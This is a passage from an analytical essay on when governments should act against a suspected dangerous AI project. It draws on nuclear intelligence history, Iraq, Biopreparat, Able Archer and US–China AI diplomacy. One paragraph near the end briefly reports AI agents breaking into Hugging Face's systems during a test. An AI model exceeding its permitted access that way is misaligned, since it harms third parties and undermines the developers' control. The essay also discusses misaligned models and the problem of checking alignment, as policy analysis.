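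At a threshold of 20%, the government should still act on every flag, although two out of three targets would be harmless. Doing nothing would lead to an average loss of 200. Acting on every flag would add a loss of 56 but avert 90, for a total loss of 166. The owners of the 3.8 harmless projects would bear much of the loss from acting without having done anything wrong, and the formula does not take their views into account.

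The result depends heavily on what share of projects is dangerous. If two of 400 projects were dangerous, the same test would produce about 42 flags, and only 4% would be correct. The result also depends on the test's error rates. Shenoy and colleagues' human auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged projects and 31% of honest ones. At those rates, the original 40 projects would produce about 13 flags, 8% of them correct, and the government shouldn't act on any of the flags.

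A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose the government runs another test, with the same 90% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate, on the 5.6 flagged projects. It would flag about two of them again, and 81% of those would be dangerous. Acting only on these would cost 20 and avert 81, for a net benefit of 61 instead of 34. The government would also act against about 0.4 harmless projects instead of 3.8.

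### When waiting is worth it

The second test takes time. Suppose the first test has flagged Greywater, so the chance that it is dangerous is 32%. The government's expected loss is 32 if it never acts and $10 + 16 = 26$ if it acts at once. If it waits for the second test and acts only on another flag, its expected loss is about 21. The value of waiting, compared with acting at once, is therefore about 5.

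That assumes Greywater does no harm in the meantime and is just as easy to stop later. If the delay lowers the chance of success from 50% to about 33%, waiting no longer has an advantage. If it lowers the chance further, the government is better off acting on the weaker evidence.

The same conflict exists with nuclear programmes. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of how three countries' intelligence services judged nuclear programmes, notes that strikes and sanctions work best early in a programme. That is usually when analysts know least about what the programme is for.

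How long a government can wait to act also depends on its capabilities. The Jewish Policy Center describes an American president who receives an unclear estimate of Iran's nuclear progress and asks for more time to be more certain. The United States could wait longer than Israel because it had bombs that could reach more deeply buried sites. A government that expects to soon lose its chance to act might therefore gain more from improving its ability to act late than from acting early.

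The claim that a window is closing needs its own evidence. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that theories of preventive war usually assume states know in advance how the balance of power will shift. In its model, states estimate future shifts from past and present strength and keep revising those estimates, and they go to war less often than the older models predict. Someone who was sure in 1985 that Japan would overtake the United States could have made a strong case that America's window was closing, but Japan did not overtake it.

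The chance to act against an AI project can end suddenly, when a developer publishes its model's parameters or a thief copies them, or gradually, as staff move work to other sites. Arnold worries that recursive self-improvement might happen faster than any agency could report it, in which case waiting for a second test could mean never acting. But if progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, the government can keep testing for years.

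### Attacks on suspects who are innocent

So far we have treated Greywater as dangerous or harmless regardless of what the government does, but its owners may react to the prospect of an attack. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model two states, one that can gain power quickly by investing in weapons and a rival that can attack it first.

If a state's rival can see perfectly whether it is investing in arms, the outcome is peace, because the state knows the rival would attack as soon as it began. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. The more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that isn't arming.

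The 20% threshold helps explain that last result, which sounds backwards. Suppose a rival has no evidence about what happens inside Greywater. If it thought the chance of a secret recursion was well above 20%, it would attack, and the owners, expecting this, wouldn't start one. If it thought the chance was well below 20%, it would never attack, and the owners could go ahead safely. So the chance tends to settle near 20%, where the rival attacks some of the time and four out of five of its attacks hit a harmless project. If sabotage always worked, the threshold would be 10%, and nine out of ten attacks would hit a harmless project.

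This game is much simpler than Debs and Monteiro's, but it shows why better weapons can lead to more mistaken attacks. Better weapons deter most of the guilty, so a larger share of the remaining suspects are innocent. The game also shows that Greywater's owners have a reason to accept inspections, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope they will, because visible projects don't have to be attacked for what hidden ones might be doing.

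The argument assumes that owners choose whether their projects are dangerous. They choose whether to start a large training run, but they don't set out to build a misaligned model. A threat of sabotage can't deter Greywater's owners from a mistake they don't know they are making.

### How often intelligence agencies have been right about nuclear weapons

Nuclear programmes give the best historical evidence of how well governments judge hidden threats. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, compared American estimates of these programmes with what later became known about them. By 2010 he had examined 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and found that the United States had overestimated the programmes of nine, according to Koch's *Weapons grade*. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper from the same project, attributes the errors mainly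 to policy, and to a lesser extent to culture and the way agencies work. Montgomery and Adam Mount published the finished study in 2014 as *Misestimation*.

Montgomery used North Korea as an example of policy distorting intelligence. American warnings about a secret uranium-enrichment programme there grew more ominous in the early 2000s, as relations worsened, and in 2010 he thought they looked dubious. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. The plant doesn't prove that the earlier warnings were accurate, but it shows how hard it can be to judge whether an estimate was right, even years later.

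Other researchers have found nuclear intelligence to be much more accurate. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Almost 80% of those he could check were correct, and the assessments went from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s. Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, calculates that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while those of continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He also finds that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

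Part of the disagreement probably comes from counting different things. Montgomery's figure is for countries, and one country can be the subject of dozens of estimates over several decades. A high accuracy rate can also come from easy cases. If 5% of the countries that analysts study are building a bomb, an analyst who always answers "no" will be right 95% of the time but miss every bomb programme. A single accuracy figure doesn't show the two rates that matter for preemption, which are how often analysts recognise a real programme and how often they accuse an innocent country.

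American analysts also underestimated one Soviet weapons program and then overestimated another. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recounts that after the Second World War, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in 1953, and General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take 20 years. The Soviets tested one in August 1949. Between 1957 and 1961, American estimates greatly exaggerated how many long-range missiles the Soviets would have. British analysts made better estimates from very similar raw intelligence because they started from different assumptions, but they then did relatively badly on shorter-range missiles.

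*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German estimates of the Indian and Argentine nuclear programmes, and finds that more information about a country's intentions did not in itself make estimates more accurate. In 1969 British intelligence assured ministers that it could give six months' warning of an Indian atmospheric nuclear test, but India exploded a device underground in May 1974 without any such warning. Only five months earlier, the British had written that India might develop "nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes", which is what India called its test. They understood the programme well but couldn't predict when India would test.

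Bollfrass found that international inspections made estimates of nuclear programmes more accurate, even when inspectors only checked the accounts of declared sites. Analysts also learned from which restrictions a government refused to accept. Both findings favour asking AI developers for access. But he also found that analysts did worse on large, complex programmes, and frontier AI companies are large and complex too. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* adds that agencies didn't habitually exaggerate, except when they expected an arms race. The United States and China already describe AI as a race, so their analysts work in the conditions most likely to produce false alarms.

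### Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They relied partly on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which specialists at the Energy Department thought were for ordinary rockets. They also relied on an informant code-named Curveball, who later admitted inventing his story about mobile weapons laboratories. Documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger turned out to be forgeries.

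UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and by early March 2003 had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and, on most counts, well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

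Iraq had helped create the suspicion. Saddam Hussein had fought Iran for most of the 1980s and wanted it to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction, which made it hard to convince the United States that he didn't. Iraq had also secretly destroyed much of its arsenal in 1991 and kept poor records, so it had little proof to give inspectors when they later asked for it.

American analysts had their own reason to assume the worst, because inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than American agencies had thought. They didn't want to be fooled again, so they read gaps in the records as concealment. If an analyst expects a guilty country to hide everything, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change her mind.

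They may still have reasoned sensibly from what they had. Friedman (2025) cites Iraq when he warns that a judgement that turned out wrong was not necessarily unreasonable. But even if 70% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that Iraq had such weapons, invading was a poor decision by the rule, because waiting carried little risk. Inspectors were inside the country, and even by the October estimate, Iraq would not have a bomb until around the end of the decade unless it got nuclear material from abroad. President Bush argued that the United States couldn't wait for final proof that might come as a mushroom cloud. He was treating $L$ as enormous and the window as nearly closed, while his officials badly underestimated $C$.

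An AI developer could face Saddam's problem if it wants to look strong to one audience and harmless to another. Greywater's owners might hint to investors that their AI was designing its successors, and find that a foreign government believed them. They would then find it even harder than Saddam did to clear themselves. Inspectors in Iraq were looking for warheads, factories and uranium, and enough visits would eventually have shown that a secret programme was very unlikely, but no number of visits to Greywater would show that its model was aligned. Iraq under inspection was also a slow threat, so waiting a few more months would have added little danger, whereas an AI might get through most of its recursive self-improvement in that time.

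### Biopreparat

In 1975 the Soviet Union ratified the treaty banning biological weapons while it was expanding the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which officially developed medicines and vaccines. It had dozens of sites and, according to one of its former leaders, more than 30,000 employees. Its plant at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

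Western agencies had some warning. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. The United States accused the Soviets of breaking the treaty, but it didn't know how large the programme was or that Biopreparat was at the centre of it. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a fermenter for growing anthrax looks much like one for making vaccines, and the treaty had no inspectors. Western governments learned both facts in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

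If each of Biopreparat's 30,000 employees had independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting the programme, someone would almost certainly have done so within months. It took about fifteen years for a senior insider to come forward. Many employees knew only their own part of the work or believed a cover story, and all of them lived under the KGB. The 0.5% figure may be reasonable for engineers in California, but Biopreparat is a reason to use a much lower one for a secret state AI project, which might also have far fewer staff.

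Missing the Soviet biological weapons programme did less harm than it could have, because the Soviet Union never used the weapons in war. Even if American intelligence had known everything in 1980, bombing Stepnogorsk would have risked nuclear war. When Britain and the United States did find out, they confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately, obtained visits to some of the sites, and later got a public admission from Boris Yeltsin.

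Like Biopreparat's buildings, Greywater's look the same whether their purpose is ordinary or dangerous. But a stockpile of anthrax stays in its tanks until somebody decides to use it, so a government that misses it for fifteen years may still have time to negotiate. If Greywater's model is misaligned and capable enough to act on its own, it could cause harm without its owners deciding to use it.

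## How rivals misread each other's intentions

A government that watches Greywater also has to judge what the government behind it wants, while that government tries to work out why anyone is watching. The two can frighten each other badly even if neither plans to attack.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they take steps of their own. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis explained why the resulting fear is hard to dispel. Leaders who know they have no plan to attack tend to assume that their rivals know it too. When a rival arms anyway, they see no reason for it to be afraid and conclude that it means to attack. The rival reasons the same way, and each side's precautions confirm the other's suspicions.

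In what Jervis called the spiral model, each side arms out of fear, and the other mistakes this for aggression. In the alternative he described, the deterrence model, the rival really is aggressive and sees concessions as weakness. Reassurance calms a frightened rival but encourages an aggressive one, so a government that mistakes one for the other will probably make things worse.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether preparations for attack look different from preparations for defence.

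| | Defence has the advantage | Attack has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look different | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone | States can see who is arming to attack, and get some warning |
| Preparations look the same | States alarm each other, but can usually afford to wait | Everyone has reason to fear the others and to strike first |

AI projects do badly on the second variable. In a single week, Greywater could use the same chips to test safeguards, answer customers' questions and design weapons. This is why Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in the "dead zone" of arms control.

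The first variable, whether AGI would favour attackers or defenders, is harder to settle. Fearon guesses that it would favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. He adds that if each side might have hacked the other's systems, both would be less sure that a complicated attack would work. But leaders act on what they believe about the balance. In 1914 European generals thought a quick offensive would win, and they hurried to attack even though machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defender.

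An AI project is probably easier to attack than to defend as long as it depends on a few large buildings and their substations. MAIM relies on this, because a threat of sabotage deters only while sabotage would work. Burying Greywater in a bunker would therefore alarm a rival, even though a bunker can't be used to attack. Jervis noticed the same reversal with nuclear weapons, where a missile shield looks defensive but could take away the other side's ability to retaliate. Mazarr's plan to disperse and harden American AI infrastructure could look to Beijing like preparation for a bid for dominance.

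### How watching changes a project

Suppose Greywater's owners are running an ordinary business and learn that a foreign agency has been mapping their substation. They might stop publishing technical reports, move some of their chips to another site and forbid staff to talk to outsiders. These are sensible precautions, but any agency would also see them as warning signs.

Suppose that before anyone threatened sabotage, 80% of dangerous projects hid in this way and only 10% of harmless ones did. Hiding would then raise the estimated probability that Greywater is dangerous from 20% to 67%. Once the threat is public, harmless projects start hiding too, say 60% of them, along with 90% of dangerous ones. Hiding should now raise the probability only to 27%. An agency that kept using the old figures could recommend sabotaging a project because the agency itself had frightened the owners into hiding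 it.

Fear of sabotage also makes owners hurry. If they expect it in the spring, they have a reason to finish training in February and skip the tests planned for March. The agency would then have made a careful developer reckless, confirming its own suspicion. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to have similar effects, taking time and money away from safety research and making developers more secretive.

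Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about how close anyone is to AGI. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer, because states would share a clearer picture of the risks. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that speed is itself dangerous because it makes developers cut corners. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, which frightened rivals are least likely to offer. Mueller lists three ways to avert an attack on an AI project: protecting it (which can include hiding it), threatening retaliation, or reassuring the rival, for example through transparency. A country that hides its data centres will find it hard to offer that kind of reassurance.

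### RYAN and Able Archer

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began an operation called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to collect signs that the West was about to strike first.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Moscow wanted its officers to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings. It also asked them to watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although Britain doesn't pay its donors. Lit windows at the Ministry of Defence could mean preparations for war, but they could also mean that staff were working on a budget or that cleaners were in the building. Gordievsky said that his colleagues didn't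 believe an attack was coming, but they reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as confirmation.

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad by late 1983. In March, President Reagan had announced a plan for a missile shield. In September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. NATO was also about to deploy new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

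From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. According to a secret 1990 review by a US presidential advisory board, the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert. The board thought his advice was right, but that he gave it without knowing how frightened the Soviets might be.

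Historians disagree about how serious the danger was. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders hadn't seen a genuine risk of imminent war. The 1990 board thought the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger". Nate Jones, who published many of the declassified documents in *Able Archer 83* (2016), takes the danger seriously. Simon Miles, drawing on Eastern European archives in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that Warsaw Pact commanders knew they were watching an exercise and that RYAN was still being built.

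Miles's argument that Soviet leaders did not come close to launching seems the stronger one, since historians have found no record of the Politburo discussing the exercise as a threat. But American officials could not have known that in 1983. They had planned a routine exercise, and most of them had no idea it might look like anything else.

The 1990 review also described a KGB computer model that combined about 40,000 weighted items into a score for Soviet power relative to American power. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45%, below the level its designers considered safe. Reading that score could have made a Soviet leader more afraid even if the West had done nothing new. A Chinese agency could build a similar model from chip counts, and China's score would be very low because of the American lead in computing power.

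### What Washington and Beijing think of each other

Many Americans describe AI as a race that China is trying to win. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI, wins.

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI but want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI. Jacob Stokes and his co-authors at CNAS also doubt that AGI is China's main goal. In August, they looked at China's approach through four lenses and found a messy mixture of all four.

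Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are racing yet, because they don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when officials fear falling behind. American policy hasn't always fitted a race either, since Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

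This evidence about Chinese intentions is good but not conclusive. China has less money and fewer chips for AI than the United States. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan attributes China's priorities partly to these shortages. If they eased, Chinese leaders might become more interested in AGI, so what China does now is not a full guide to what it wants. A government secretly pursuing superintelligence would also have good reason to emphasize AI's uses in factories and hospitals when speaking publicly.

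Chip controls show how a spiral can start. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022 and 2023, largely to keep them from the Chinese military. Chan says the restrictions shocked the Chinese government, which responded with an enormous programme to make its own chips. He, too, compares the programme to the Manhattan Project. An American official who forgot about the restrictions could easily take it as proof that China was racing. The programme would also make Chinese projects harder to assess, because outsiders can't trace chips made in China as easily as chips they sell there.

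There is less public evidence on how China reads American intentions. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite a study by Xiao of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The researchers consistently treated the abilities of its developer, DeepMind, as part of American state power, although DeepMind is based in London and its only American link mentioned here is its owner, a US company. A Chinese analyst who made the same assumption about Greywater would mistake a company's project for a government one.

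More reassuringly, Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the results and put them to better use. Its leaders might then see no reason to attack and would concentrate on espionage. But an American agency that caught Chinese spies inside Greywater might still mistake them for saboteurs.

### How a leader could signal restraint

A week after the NATO exercise Able Archer, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that the United States ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to attack. It is harder to get a frightened rival to believe such an assurance than to give one.

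Patell and Guest, researchers at two AI policy institutes, consider how the United States could show that it would not "trample" other countries, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Private assurances are what game theorists call cheap talk, because an aggressive government can give them as easily as a peaceful one. Patell and Guest therefore look at signals that require some sacrifice.

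| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands (the state pays only if it breaks its word) | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty | Voters may not punish a broken promise to a rival |
| Sunk or installment cost (the state pays whatever it does later) | Paying for research on making AI systems obey their rules | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible cost (the state pays now and gets it back by keeping its word) | Chips in another country, which seizes them if the United States attacks | The chips may be worth little compared with dominance |
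| Foreclosure (the state makes trampling impossible) | AI systems that refuse to help with it | Outsiders can't easily verify this |

The model shows why many gestures would fail despite the sacrifice they involve. Suppose each side would lose 30 in a preventive war, and China would lose 100 if the United States dominated it. An aggressive American government would gain 200 from dominance, while a restrained one would gain nothing. China thinks there is a 40% chance that the government is aggressive, so it expects to lose 40 by waiting. It expects to lose only 30 by attacking, so it attacks.

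Suppose the United States could give up 20 to make a gesture of goodwill. If China would take the gesture as proof of restraint, a restrained government would make it to avoid losing 30 in a war. An aggressive government would make it too, because it would avoid the same war and go on to win 200. Since both kinds of government would make the gesture, its likelihood ratio is 1, and China should still put the chance of aggression at 40%.

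A large enough penalty for breaking a promise lets China rely on the promise without knowing whether the other government is aggressive. If an aggressive government would gain 200 from dominance, a penalty of 50 still leaves it 150 ahead, so it will break its promise. If the penalty is 250, it will keep its word. Patell and Guest show that the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from dominance.

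A penalty that large is hard to find because the promise concerns a time when the promiser would be far more powerful. Foreign governments could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them, and a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial after AI had multiplied the American economy. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A sincere promise could also fail because of what they call the type shift problem, in which the people in charge change, or the same people come to want more once they could have it.

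Guarantees that make trampling impossible would avoid both problems, but rivals would have to check them. China would need to know that no American AI system would help with trampling, that nobody had retrained one to do so, and that the United States had no secret systems. Checking the first means judging how a model will behave, which even developers struggle to do. Weapons with built-in limits might be easier to check. A missile that switches itself off outside a permitted area only needs to detect its location, whereas one that fires only in response to an attack needs to detect the attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool it.

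The United States could take some smaller steps now, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The wording of that requirement would matter. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, but an AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. Signals can also backfire, as new oversight rules for secret weapons designed by AI would suggest that such weapons were on the way.

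Such steps might be enough if the rival is uncertain. Suppose China thinks there is an 80% chance that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, a 70% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 60% chance that it would then trample China. The chance of all three is about 34%, so China expects to lose 34 by waiting, and it attacks. If modest measures lower the chance of trampling to 50%, the expected loss falls to 28, and China waits. Patell and Guest think this uncertainty is more realistic than China being certain of both American dominance and American aggression.

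However, their proposal covers only the American government's choices. China could be fully convinced of American restraint and still fear that Greywater's owners would lose control of their system. To calm that fear, the United States would have to give China evidence it can check about the developers' conduct and the model's alignment.

### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The two sides discussed it again during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,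 2026). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

The term "super intelligence" could cause a misunderstanding, because Trump and his officials use it to mean AI in general, while most of the literature uses it for systems far beyond human ability. In November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that Americans had just invented super intelligence, according to Interfax-Ukraine. An analyst who took that literally would think the United States had already won the race to build such systems.

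On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the US-China dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

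A hotline between the American and Chinese governments could help them avoid misreading each other's intentions. Suppose that during a test, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. China might think the American government had attacked it, and a quick call could explain what had happened. But the American government could only explain an incident it knew about, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. China would also want evidence, since a government that had ordered the attack would probably blame an accident too.

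Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. It also cites Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported that Xi called more generally for keeping AI under human control. Neither account explains how one side would check the other's compliance.

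The same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or hold back AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His government had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips days before the meeting, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. If Chinese officials weigh actions more heavily than words, they probably judged American intentions more by the chip restrictions than by the dialogue.

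Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Xi may believe him, but Trump has only about two years left in office, and recursive self-improvement might not start until after he leaves. The two men are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government has announced anything that would let it inspect the other's AI projects.
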